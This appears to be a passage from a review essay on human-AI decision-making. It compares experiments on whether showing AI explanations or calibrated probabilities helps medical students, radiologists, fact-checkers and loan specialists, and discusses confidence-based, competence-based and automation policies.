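A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, got 41% of the hard questions right, but its AUROC was 0.41, so its wrong answers tended to have higher confidence than its right ones. An accuracy of 41% is below the average break-even point, so hiding explanations might help on these questions. But a confidence-based rule would tend to show the explanations for wrong answers and hide those for right ones. Hiding all explanations for such questions would be better, if a hospital could recognise the questions in advance.

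### Who is skilled enough to do without explanations

The case for a competence-based rule depends on whether explanations harm the more accurate half of the students. The published effects for the top two quarters work out to net gains of 1.7 and 0.4 points, or about 1 point on average. The standard error is also roughly 1 point, so a small loss is possible. The paper's miscalculated figures for these quarters, +0.7 and −2.0, would support withholding explanations from these students. But the paper's printed figures for all four quarters average 1.6 points, which doesn't fit the overall gain of 3.3.

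The experiment does suggest a better way to set the pass mark. Explanations raised accuracy by about 14 points when only the AI was right, lowered it by about 14 when only the student was right, and otherwise made little difference. The net effect is therefore roughly

14 × (share of cases where only the AI is right − share where only the student is right).

Cases that the AI and the student both get right add equally to each one's accuracy, so the difference in brackets is the AI's accuracy minus the student's. The students' first answers were right in about 52% of cases. The formula predicts a gain of 14 × (0.73 − 0.52), or about 3 points, close to the 3.3 that Khanna and colleagues found.

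By this reasoning, explanations stop helping when the reader is about as accurate as the AI. A doctor who is right 85% of the time would lose about 1.7 points by seeing explanations from an AI that is right 73% of the time. The pass mark for a competence-based rule should therefore depend on the AI's accuracy, not on the average skill of the staff. As models improve, fewer doctors will score above it. The calculation assumes that explanations sway skilled doctors as much as they sway students, which the experiment can't show.

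The best rule can therefore change with the AI's accuracy. For the more accurate half of the students, the break-even AI accuracy is about 64%, so withholding explanations from them would help if the AI were right 60% of the time and hurt if it were right 90% of the time. The earlier draft reports that its ranking of the rules stays the same from 60% to 90%.

### What remains of the case for selective rules

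The strongest remaining argument is for combining the two conditions, which Khanna and colleagues briefly suggest. A hospital could hide an explanation only when the reader is highly skilled and a good signal shows that the AI is likely to be wrong. Few cases would meet both conditions, so the overall gain would probably be small.

It would be hard to justify hiding explanations from most readers to save time. The time saved can outweigh a slight improvement in the decision, but at $11,000 per error, a gain of 2 percentage points is worth $220 per case, far more than a minute or two of a doctor's time. The conclusion would hold even if the true value were a tenth of that.

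The proposal to require randomised trials is the best of the three, and it doesn't depend on the welfare table. The effects of explanations vary with the AI's accuracy and the reader's skill, so a hospital would learn more from a developer's own tests than from an average for one group of students. The proposal to permit confidence thresholds may be unnecessary in the EU, where the AI Act doesn't clearly require that doctors see an explanation with every output.

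The researchers could resolve some of the uncertainty by publishing data they already have on each question, including the AI's confidence, whether the AI was right, and the students' answers before and after the advice. Anyone could then calculate the net effect below the threshold directly instead of inferring it from averages. According to Khanna's entry in the trial registry, no public data are available. The entry also doesn't list a confidence threshold or a split by competence among the planned outcomes, so the policy comparison is best treated as exploratory.

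A new experiment would need to include many more of the AI's mistakes, since four can't represent the ways a model goes wrong. It would also need a larger number of skilled participants. Detecting a net effect of 1 point among the more accurate half would take roughly nine times as many students as took part in Wuhan.

Most importantly, the experiment should assign people to the rules themselves. In Wuhan, each student saw explanations either every time or never, so students could infer nothing about a particular answer from a missing explanation. Under a confidence-based rule, doctors would soon learn that a missing explanation means the AI's confidence is low. They might then check the recommendation more carefully, a benefit the published comparison leaves out. They might also trust every explained answer more than they should. Rules that use past decisions to directly estimate the benefit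 of showing advice could account for these reactions, as long as those decisions came from people already working under a selective rule.

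## Chest X-rays and factual claims: do other experiments agree?

In the Wuhan experiment, explanations moved medical students towards the AI's answer by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. If explanations always have this effect, the decision to show them should depend mainly on whether the AI is more accurate than the reader. Other experiments often find the same pattern, but the exceptions suggest that the decision should also depend on whether the reader can check the explanation.

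### Text and heat maps

In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues showed 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. The participants had some training in reading X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each image, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The suggestions were right 70% of the time. Each participant saw 20 images in each of four formats: the suggestion alone, with a heat map of the areas that most influenced the system, with a short text, and with both.

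Across all the images, the explanation's format made no significant difference to accuracy. But when the suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw text with a heat map, and 6.2 points less than those who saw only a heat map. These differences are between kinds of explanation, so they don't show that text is worse than no explanation.

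Three radiologists also rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation of a wrong suggestion can still score well. For example, it might accurately point out a shadow that a haemorrhage could cause, even though the patient has no haemorrhage. Participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion when it came with one of the better-rated explanations than when it had none.

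Explanations helped when their quality matched the advice, with good explanations for correct suggestions and poor ones for wrong suggestions. In those cases, Kayser and colleagues' figures imply that participants were right 77.3% of the time with no explanation, 76.5% with text, 79.1% with a heat map and 83.6% with both. These figures put the gain from seeing both at 6.3 points, but the paper gives it as 4.3 elsewhere. When the quality didn't match the advice, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points and the combination by 3.9, though the second drop could be due to chance. Some effects lose significance after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the gain from the combination remains significant.

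A heat map that highlights the wrong part of the lung gives a doctor a reason to doubt the AI's suggestion, while a poor text explanation seems to raise less doubt. When correct suggestions came with poor explanations, participants were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, because the poor text made them less likely to doubt the suggestions. They also preferred text, and judged the system with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the same model made all the suggestions.

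Specialists may get more from heat maps. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 points more accurate at finding lung lesions. The radiologists were more likely to follow advice when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. But Kayser and colleagues cite another study in which maps showing the location of lung nodules didn't improve performance, so the radiologists' skill is at best part of the reason the heat maps helped them.

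### Plain reasons and persuasive ones

The experiment in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested persuasion directly. Its 320 participants read short profiles and judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Some participants saw only GPT-4o's prediction, which was right in roughly 70% of cases, and others also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

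Neutral explanations produced the clearest increase in reliance on the AI, while extremely persuasive ones produced no significant increase. Accuracy didn't change significantly in any group, although an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and reduce accuracy.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports results that look more favourable to explanations, but it cautions against concluding that they helped people tell right advice from wrong. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell only from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could easily be chance. On the log-odds scale used in the analysis, explanations increased the tendency to follow right advice by 0.23 and wrong advice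 by 0.09. The difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.17, so the results are compatible with explanations increasing both tendencies equally.

### Explanations that changed little

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and stated how certain it was. It was right on half the claims, and its certainty was high on half and low on the other half. One group saw reasons for the verdict, a second saw reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third saw neither. Everyone could open the two documents the system had used. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

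| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Reasons for uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people used the verdicts. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. That may be true, but the experiment is too small to show it. People given reasons for the verdict used it 3 to 4 points more often whether it was right or wrong, which is the pattern we'd expect from amplification. But each group made only about 280 decisions on right verdicts and 280 on wrong ones, so these differences have standard errors of about 4 points. The experiment could have missed an effect as large as the one on the medical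 students.

The clearer result is that people who saw explanations opened fewer documents, partly relying on the explanations instead of the evidence they were supposed to help assess.

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, found a similar shift by tracking the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, most of whom planned shifts as part of their job. The software suggested six changes to a schedule, either alone or with brief explanations such as "reduction of overstaffing". With explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Explanations hardly changed the average total viewing time (about 163 seconds without them and 162 with them) or the average number of suggestions accepted (4.44 without and 4.50 with). The study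 didn't classify suggestions as right or wrong, so it can't show whether spending less time looking at the schedule did any harm.

In a third experiment, reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, 27 students solved up to 16 visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation, which was either a text or a heat map.

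| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanation made students more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy stayed at 33.7% when the AI was wrong and fell from 64.8% to 62.0% when it was right. The sample is small, and people who have already answered twice may be reluctant to change their minds again. But a follow-up with 100 students, who each answered only once, also found that neither text nor heat-map explanations significantly improved accuracy compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

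### When checking is easier than doing the task

The best evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies with 731 people. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its path through the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

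The researchers reasoned that people can solve the maze themselves, check the AI's answer or simply accept it. They expected an explanation to reduce over-reliance only if it made checking much easier. In small mazes, which people could solve easily, highlighting made no difference. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), it reduced over-reliance and, in an exploratory analysis, also improved accuracy.

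The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants saw the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves, and they did no better than those who saw the suggestion alone. In another study, the path changed colour after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw that version.

People also checked more when a right answer paid more. Vasconcelos and colleagues offered a bonus of either 1 cent or 50 cents per maze, and over-reliance was lower with the larger bonus. If checking always reveals the right exit, it raises the chance of earning the bonus from 80% to 100%, which is worth 10 cents with the larger bonus and a fifth of a cent with the smaller one. If the AI were right 95% of the time, checking for the larger bonus would be worth 2.5 cents. People therefore have less reason to check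 explanations as models improve, even though each remaining mistake may be just as serious.

Mazes are an unusually favourable case. A path is close to a proof, because anyone can see whether it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, and the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly wrong path. A reader can't check a paragraph recommending atorvastatin in the same way. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone because most explanations don't help the person verify the answer.

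More recent experiments give this idea some support. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review that covers the experiment. It is less clear whether people checked the sources. Warren and colleagues describe a question-answering study with similar results in which people clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time, so a reputable name may have been enough to reassure them. In their own experiment, where the documents opened on the same screen, almost everyone opened at least one.

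The strongest recent result comes from the law school admission questions in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. With AI-written explanations, students followed 89.2% of the AI's right answers, compared with 62.5% when they saw only the answer. They also corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers, up from 27.5%. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, above the AI's own 60%. These questions contain everything a reader needs to check an argument, which may be why the explanations helped.

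That can't be the whole reason, because accuracy was only 55.5% with explanations written by human experts for the same questions. Each group also had just 20 students, and each student saw only four wrong answers.

Researchers risk circular reasoning if they call an explanation checkable only after finding that it helped. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) offers a way to avoid this by directly measuring whether a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. It finds that adding relevant outside information improves scores on this measure without retraining the model.

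### Reading effort or persuasion

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, propose that explanations, correct or not, do harm by exhausting people. In their account, comparing the AI's reasoning with their own uses up readers' working memory and makes them feel less in control. When their sense of control falls too low, they disengage.

Their model gives the average growth rate of this sense of control as

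μ(I) = 0.10 − 0.05I − 0.01I²

where I is the amount of information, from 0 to 5. The rate becomes negative when I passes about 1.5, so more information than that gradually wears the reader down. The model recommends giving detailed explanations to people who feel in control and withholding them from people who are overloaded.

The evidence for this proposal comes from simulations. Margondai and Mouloua ran 5,000 simulated cases per condition, and the results matched their formulas. But the simulations used those same formulas, so the match tests the mathematics, not how people behave. They also assumed that decision quality rises and then falls as information increases. An experiment with people was still under way when they wrote the paper.

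The existing data don't fit the proposal well. It predicts that overloaded people will stop using the AI's advice, but most of the harm in these experiments came from people following the advice too readily. In the X-ray study, participants took 36.0 seconds per image with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both. If reading effort caused the harm, participants should have done at least as badly with both as with text alone, but they did better with both when the AI's advice was wrong.

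The account based on the effort of checking has much better support. It fits the failure of written directions in the mazes and the drop in over-reliance when bonuses were larger. But it mainly accounts for why an explanation fails to help. The written directions were hard to check, yet people did no worse with them than with no explanation. To account for harm, we also have to assume that readers treat a plausible reason as evidence that the answer is right. No experiment here varies reading effort and plausibility independently.

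### Which conditions go with help or harm

The column on checking in this table is a judgement, because only the maze studies deliberately varied how hard explanations were to check.

| Task and format | Readers | AI accuracy | Easy to check? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large mazes, highlighted path | Lay people | 80% | Yes | Help: less over-reliance |
| Mazes, written directions | Lay people | 80% | No | No effect |
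| Law school questions, AI-written text | Students | 60% | Fairly | Help: more right advice followed, more wrong advice corrected |
| Chest X-rays, text and heat map | Non-specialist doctors and students | 70% | Fairly | Help when explanation quality matched the advice; no overall effect |
| Chest X-rays, text alone | Non-specialist doctors and students | 70% | Partly | Harm when a good text supported wrong advice; no overall effect |
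| Income and grades, neutral text | Lay people | About 70% | No | More reliance; no effect on accuracy |
| Factual claims, text with documents | Lay people | 50% | Yes | No clear effect on reliance; fewer documents opened |
| Visual puzzles, text or heat map | Students | 60% in the larger study | No | No effect on accuracy; more confidence in the staged study |
| Nurse schedules, brief text | Mostly shift planners | Not measured | Partly | No effect on acceptance; less attention to the schedule |

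Ease of checking fits the results better than the other conditions do, though not perfectly. AI accuracy shows no clear pattern across the experiments, though it still matters within each one. The table provides little evidence about skill because none of these experiments compared experts and novices on the same task. Format matters mainly because it affects what people can check. Text worked well for verbal arguments but badly for mazes, where a line drawn on the picture worked.

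### Choosing a trigger

These results favour showing an explanation only when the screen also gives the reader a practical way to check it, a condition missing from the rules considered so far. A hospital could decide in advance which types of task meet this condition and test the rule in a trial, without relying on a confidence score for every output.

For the doctor choosing a lipid-lowering drug, the system could link the claim that the patient has had a heart attack to the patient's record, and the claim that statins come first to the guideline. The preference for adding fenofibrate later is a matter of judgement and harder to check, so the system could leave it out or label it as a judgement.

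A rule that hides explanations when the model's confidence is low may hide them where they would be most useful. In the mazes, highlighted paths helped only when the task was hard. If cases that are hard for people also tend to lower the model's confidence, the rule will often hide an explanation that would have let the reader catch a mistake. This objection applies only when readers can check the explanation; otherwise, hiding it for doubtful answers makes more sense.

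Since explanations draw attention away from schedules and documents, a system could also delay its explanation until the reader has examined the evidence and given a first answer. But the staged experiment suggests that a late explanation may make people surer of their answer without improving it. A doctor who feels surer may be less likely to ask for a second opinion.

Developers should also be careful about showing only explanations that look good. In the X-ray study, a poor explanation helped people reject a wrong suggestion. A filter that hid weak explanations, or rewrote them to sound better, would remove that warning.

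## Fact-checking with AI: show the probability, withhold it or automate

Most of the experiments described so far always showed the AI's answer and varied the reasons given with it. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) vary whether people see the AI's probability. Their participants see no reasons, so the results bear on explanations only indirectly. They also consider letting the AI decide some cases alone, an option the disclosure rules leave out. They find that when people decide every case, they should see the probability. But once the AI decides the cases it is confident about, showing people the probability for the rest adds almost nothing.

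### One curve for comparing policies

The task is to classify statements as true or false. An AI system gives each statement a calibrated probability x of being true. Agarwal and colleagues define V(x) as the chance that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x.

Suppose the AI gives half of the statements a 50% probability of being true and the other half 90%. People who see these ratings judge 62% of the first group correctly and 86% of the second, an average of 74%. The system could instead pool the two groups and report 70% for every statement. That would be honest, since 70% of all the statements are true. Accuracy would then be V(0.7). If that is 69%, pooling lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points.

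Pooling never helps if V is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the curve never falls below the curve. Full disclosure is then the best policy for cases that people decide. This is Iqbal and Rainforth's concave-loss condition, stated for accuracy instead of loss.

V need not be convex. If people look hard for evidence when they see 70% but don't bother when they see 90%, V(0.7) might be 78%, and reporting 70% for every statement would then beat full disclosure by 4 points.

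Automation can be more accurate than either showing or withholding the AI's probability. If the AI calls every statement in the 90% group true, it is right 90% of the time, compared with 86% for people who see its rating. In the 50% group it would be right only half the time, compared with 62% for people. Automating the first group and leaving the second to people gives an average of 76%. More generally, the AI is right with probability x if it answers "true" and 1 − x if it answers "false", so it should decide alone wherever V(x) is below the larger of the two. An ideal reasoner would never do worse than the AI, because she could always copy its answer, so automation improves accuracy only because people sometimes overrule the AI when they shouldn't.

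The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability that the AI's message implies. People must be equally accurate whether they read "70%" or "either 50% or 90%, with equal chance". If this holds, researchers can measure V once, by showing people every probability, and then predict how accurate people would be under untested policies.

The assumption can hold even if people reason poorly. They can give the AI too little weight, or try less hard when it is confident, as long as these reactions depend only on the probability they see. The assumption generally fails when the person and the AI have the same information. In the extreme case, their information is identical. If the message is "50%", that information gives no clue to the answer, and the person gets half of the statements right. If the message is "either 0% or 100%, with equal chance", the information settles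 the answer, and the person gets them all right, even though both messages imply a probability of 50%. In the fact-checking experiment, people's unaided judgments were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones).

### Five policies in one experiment

In July 2024, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. With each statement, they saw a probability from GPT-4o that the researchers had calibrated. Participants, unlike GPT-4o, could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and giving accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning $20.

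Participants got 73.5% of the statements right, almost the same as the 73.3% GPT-4o would have got alone, but they were right on different statements. When GPT-4o gave a probability of 50%, people got 62% right, compared with 50% for the AI. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had copied GPT-4o. The curve of their accuracy against GPT-4o's probability looked roughly convex, and a statistical test found no evidence against convexity.

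Agarwal and colleagues used this curve to design policies and predict their accuracy. In September 2024 they tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy. The accuracy figures in the table cover all statements, including those the AI decided.

| Policy | What happens | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation with disclosure | AI decides below 33% and above 69%; people see its probability for the rest | 75.1% | 74.9% |
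| Automation without disclosure | AI decides up to 39% and from 68%; people learn only that 57% of the rest are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| Disclosure only | People decide everything and see every probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Stoplight | People decide everything and see one of three values: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Neither | People decide everything and learn only that 65% of all statements are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

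When people decided everything, withholding the probability lowered performance by about 3.5 points. When the AI decided the confident cases, withholding it lowered performance by only 0.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This may be because the curve V is fairly flat between 33% and 69%. A person in that range does about as well whether she sees 45%, sees 60% or knows only the average, since she has to rely mostly on her own search in each case.

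Automation with disclosure was 1.6 percentage points more accurate than letting GPT-4o decide everything, because people judged the statements that GPT-4o was unsure about. Hardly any of the gain came from people combining its advice with what they knew. The researchers calculated that a computer combining each person's stated probability with the AI's would have reached 75.3% accuracy, barely better than dividing the statements between people and the AI.

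Withholding the probability under automation also saved time, mainly because the AI then decided more of the statements. Averaged over all statements, people spent about 16 seconds on each without disclosure and 20 with it.

The predictions from the first stage were all within 1.6 points of the measured results. The largest error was for the policy with neither automation nor disclosure, where people did better than predicted. This is probably because the statements GPT-4o is confident about are also easier for people, which slightly violates the assumption. With a curve estimated from the second group of participants, this error grows to 2.0 points, but the predictions for automation with disclosure and for the stoplight policy fit slightly better.

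Better models strengthen the case for automation. The August 2026 version of the paper estimates the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, which classified 86.4% of the statements correctly when it could search the web. If people still responded as they did in 2024, those who saw Sol's probability for every statement would classify only 83.0% correctly. The best policy would leave 13.9% of the statements to people, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o, and would be 86.7% accurate, only 0.3 percentage points better than Sol alone. No experiment has tested these estimates with people.

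Higher average accuracy may not justify automation when the decision is about a person. Under the best policy in the experiment, GPT-4o decides alone at a probability of 70%, where 30% of its verdicts are wrong. That may be tolerable for Wikipedia trivia, but a borrower who is refused a loan could reasonably object that nobody looked at her case. In the EU, a lender that automated its high-confidence decisions would be subject to the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. Applicants could then ask for human review and an explanation, which would use up some of the time that automation saves.

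### Why people gave the AI too little weight

Participants did worse than the AI on statements it was confident about because they didn't move far enough towards its answers. The evidence mostly suggests that they trusted themselves too much, not that they distrusted the AI. They were wrong about 29% of the statements they called certainly false and 16% of those they called certainly true.

To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how participants combined their own information with the AI's probability. They calculated that accuracy would rise by 1.7 points if people judged the reliability of their own information correctly, but by only 0.1 points if they corrected the weight they gave the AI. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance, and it assumes that everyone combines information in the same way.

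The medical students in Wuhan made the opposite mistake and relied on the AI too much. They knew only that it was more than 70% accurate, whereas the fact-checkers saw a calibrated probability for each statement and could look for evidence themselves. Either difference might explain the contrast.

If the main problem is overconfidence, showing people how often their own judgments are wrong might help more than explaining the AI's answer. But the fact-checkers saw the correct answer after every statement and were still overconfident.

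Seeing the AI's probability also made people try less hard. They spent an average of 44.6 seconds per statement, compared with 48.3 seconds without it, and used outside sources for 63% of statements rather than 69%. The reduction was greatest when the AI was confident. People spent about 40% less time on a statement rated at 100% than on one rated at 50%.

The researchers estimate that this lowered the chance of a person's own information pointing to the right answer by only 0.1 points overall, though by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated below 25%. The effect can be larger. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which more precise AI advice reduced recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and less precise advice led to better decisions. A curve measured in that setting would probably not be convex.

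### What people can infer from silence

Someone who knows when a system withholds its probability can learn something from a blank screen. Suppose a system shows its probability only when it is below 20% or above 80%. A blank then means that the result is uncertain, with a probability from 20% to 80%. If the hidden probabilities average 55%, a person who understands the rule should treat a blank as a probability of 55%.

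The model includes this response. If a policy hides the probability for a group of cases, people's accuracy on those cases is V evaluated at their average probability. For example, under automation without disclosure, the statements left to people have an average probability of 57%, so people's accuracy on them is V(0.57), or 64%. Changing which statements the AI decides changes that average, and therefore how people judge the rest.

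Predictions of people's accuracy can be badly off if they ignore how people respond to the policy itself. Suppose the AI declares true every statement that it rates as more than 58% likely to be true, and passes the rest to people without a probability. Predicting people's accuracy from how well they judged those remaining statements when they were mixed in with all the others gives 61.2%. Agarwal and colleagues predict 65.3%, because people who know that the AI has removed the statements most likely to be true will be readier to answer "false". They didn't test this policy, but the two methods also give different predictions for the stoplight policy, and there Agarwal and colleagues' prediction was much closer to the measured results.

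People's ability to learn a rule also limits how much a designer can gain by exaggerating the AI's confidence. Because people give the AI too little weight, a system could report 100% whenever the true probability is 75% or more, and exaggerate low probabilities in a similar way. The researchers estimate that accuracy would be 74.7% if people took these reports at face value, but would fall to 73.3% once they learned what the reports meant, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest disclosure.

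When the researchers withheld individual probabilities, they told participants the average for the group, such as 57%, so the experiment doesn't show that people can work out what a missing probability means. A doctor who sees a blank space might not know the rule for withholding output, or might assume that the software had failed. A hospital that hides low-confidence output should therefore say on the screen that the AI is unsure.

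Users can infer a withheld probability much better than a withheld explanation. If a confidence-based rule hides the reasons for recommending atorvastatin, the doctor can infer that the model's confidence is low, but not which part of the patient's history most influenced the recommendation. Under a competence-based rule, a missing explanation gives her no information about the patient. So although hiding middling probabilities did almost no harm in this experiment, hiding the reasons in the same cases could do more.

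### Loan specialists did better with less detail

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, reach a different conclusion about disclosure. They asked 149 American loan specialists, with an average of 12 years' experience, to approve or refuse applications for real loans whose outcomes were known. An AI model estimated the probability that each applicant would repay on time. Each specialist judged ten applications without AI, ten with the exact probability, and ten with each of three simpler messages, which showed only whether the AI's estimate was above or below a threshold of 30%, 50% or 70%.

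| What the specialist saw from the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact probability | 69.8% |
| Above or below 30% | 68.8% |
| Above or below 50% | 73.8% |
| Above or below 70% | 66.6% |

The message with the 50% threshold beat the exact probability by 4 points, with a standard error of 1.7. Specialists also decided about 7% faster with it. The other two thresholds did no better than showing nothing, so simplifying the output helps only if the threshold is well chosen.

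A vaguer message can help because it makes weak recommendations more persuasive. Suppose the AI gives an applicant a 58% chance of repaying, but a specialist has doubts. If she sees "58%", she may refuse the loan. If she sees only "above 50%", and 80% of applicants in that group repay, she is more likely to approve it. The vaguer message also makes the AI's strongest recommendations look weaker, but she will usually follow those anyway.

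The specialists in this experiment would have done best by always following the AI. It had all the information on the application and more, and their own judgments added nothing to its prediction. The AI alone would have been right 82% of the time, 8 percentage points more often than people who saw the best message. Dreyfuss and Hoong set full automation aside because lenders often need a person to make the final decision, for legal and other reasons.

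The fact-checking data also favor a simpler message when the goal is to get people to follow the AI. Agarwal and colleagues redrew their curve using how likely people were to agree with the AI instead of how likely they were to be right. The new curve wasn't convex, and the best policy without automation was a two-valued message split at about 52%. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to. A simpler message gets people to agree with the AI more often, which helps only if they have little to add.

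The studies also differ on how much it helps to tailor the display to each person. Dreyfuss and Hoong predict that choosing the best threshold for each specialist would add 2.5 points on average. Agarwal and colleagues predict gains of at most half a point from separate policies for stronger and weaker fact-checkers. Their result gives little support to a rule based on competence, at least for showing probabilities. Systems that learn from past decisions when to show advice can tailor the display more finely.

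### Radiologists and overlapping evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of professional radiologists, found that AI predictions didn't improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information that the AI lacked did. Withholding the AI's prediction improved accuracy in some cases, and the best design assigned most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

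The radiologists mistakenly gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. The second mistake can make advice harmful, but giving advice too little weight can't do so by itself, as Whitmeyer's analysis shows.

Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow that raises the probability of disease from 50% to 60%, and the AI also reports 60% because of the same shadow. The correct probability is still 60%. If she counts her reading and the AI's as independent evidence, she multiplies odds of 1.5 by 1.5 and gets odds of 2.25, a probability of about 69%. If treatment is worthwhile only above a probability of two-thirds, she will treat a patient she would have correctly left untreated without the AI.

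An explanation could help here in a way that a probability can't. If the AI highlighted the shadow, the radiologist might realise that its output gave her no new information. Agarwal and colleagues note that little research has examined how explanations relate to the overlap between the information available to people and to AI systems.

### Why the three settings favour different policies

| | Fact-checking | Loans | Radiology |
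|---|---|---|---|
| People | Members of the public | Loan specialists | Radiologists |
| What they could add to the AI's prediction | Results of a web search | Nothing | Contextual information |
| Effect of showing the exact probability | Gain of about 3.5 points | Gain of 2 points, possibly chance | No gain on average |
| Better than showing it for every case | Automating confident cases | A two-valued message; full automation would be more accurate still | Giving each case to a person or the AI |

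Whether people can add information the AI lacks seems to matter most. The fact-checkers could look things up and GPT-4o couldn't, so they were useful when it was unsure, and seeing the exact probability helped them judge when to rely on it. The loan specialists had no information that the AI lacked, so they did better with a message that made them disagree with it less.

The radiologists did have something to add, but they used the AI's predictions poorly. By one estimate, they gave them about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence would deserve, compared with four-fifths for the fact-checkers. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to advice.

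The disagreement may also be partly due to wording. The loan specialists read a message beginning with "Yes" or "No", which looks like a recommendation. The fact-checkers saw only percentages, even under the stoplight policy, and did equally well whether they saw three values or the full range. To separate these causes, an experiment would have to give the same people the same cases and independently vary the wording and the AI's access to their information.

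## Learning from data when to show AI advice

Fact-checkers did better when they saw the AI's exact probability, while loan specialists did better with a cruder message. A designer who doesn't know which group her users resemble can record how people decide with and without the advice, then show it only for the kinds of case where it helps. *Should I Stay or Should I Show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for doing this and tests it on people. The researchers showed or hid a model's prediction or a set of candidate labels, not an explanation. A hospital could use the same method to decide when to show explanations, but we can't tell from these results how much it would gain.

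### Why the hardest cases aren't always the right ones

The method depends on the value of disclosure for each kind of case, which is people's expected error without the information minus their expected error with it. Giacchetta and colleagues calculate it from the decisions people actually make, so it can be negative. (The break-even probability for explanations is the point where it changes sign.)

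Suppose an organisation can show the information in at most a share B of cases, because it costs money to obtain or time to read. The best rule is to rank cases by value and show the information from the top down, stopping when the budget runs out or the value reaches zero. In symbols, it discloses when

value ≥ max(0, q)

where q is the cut-off that only the top share B of cases reach. The zero makes the budget a ceiling and not a target.

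Choosing when to show advice by a model's confidence can go wrong, whether the rule picks the cases where the model is most certain or the hard cases, where it is least certain. In an invented example, an employee has to judge whether five emails are fraudulent, and her office can show her a model's prediction for two of them.

| Email | Chance the model is wrong | Employees' error alone | Employees' error with the prediction | Value of disclosure |
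|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd but genuine request from a supplier | 45% | 30% | 42% | −12 |
| Garbled delivery notice | 40% | 42% | 40% | +2 |
| Polished fake invoice | 20% | 45% | 25% | +20 |
| Fake password reset | 10% | 30% | 16% | +14 |
| Crude lottery scam | 5% | 4% | 5% | −1 |

With no predictions, the average error is 30.2%. The uncertainty rule shows predictions for the supplier's request and the delivery notice, which raises the error to 32.2%. The value rule shows them for the invoice and the password reset, which lowers the error to 23.4%. Showing predictions for the two emails where the model is most certain gives 27.6%, because one of them is a lottery scam that hardly anyone falls for. If the office could show up to four predictions, the value rule would add only the delivery notice, for an error of 23.0%. Showing all five would give 25.6%.

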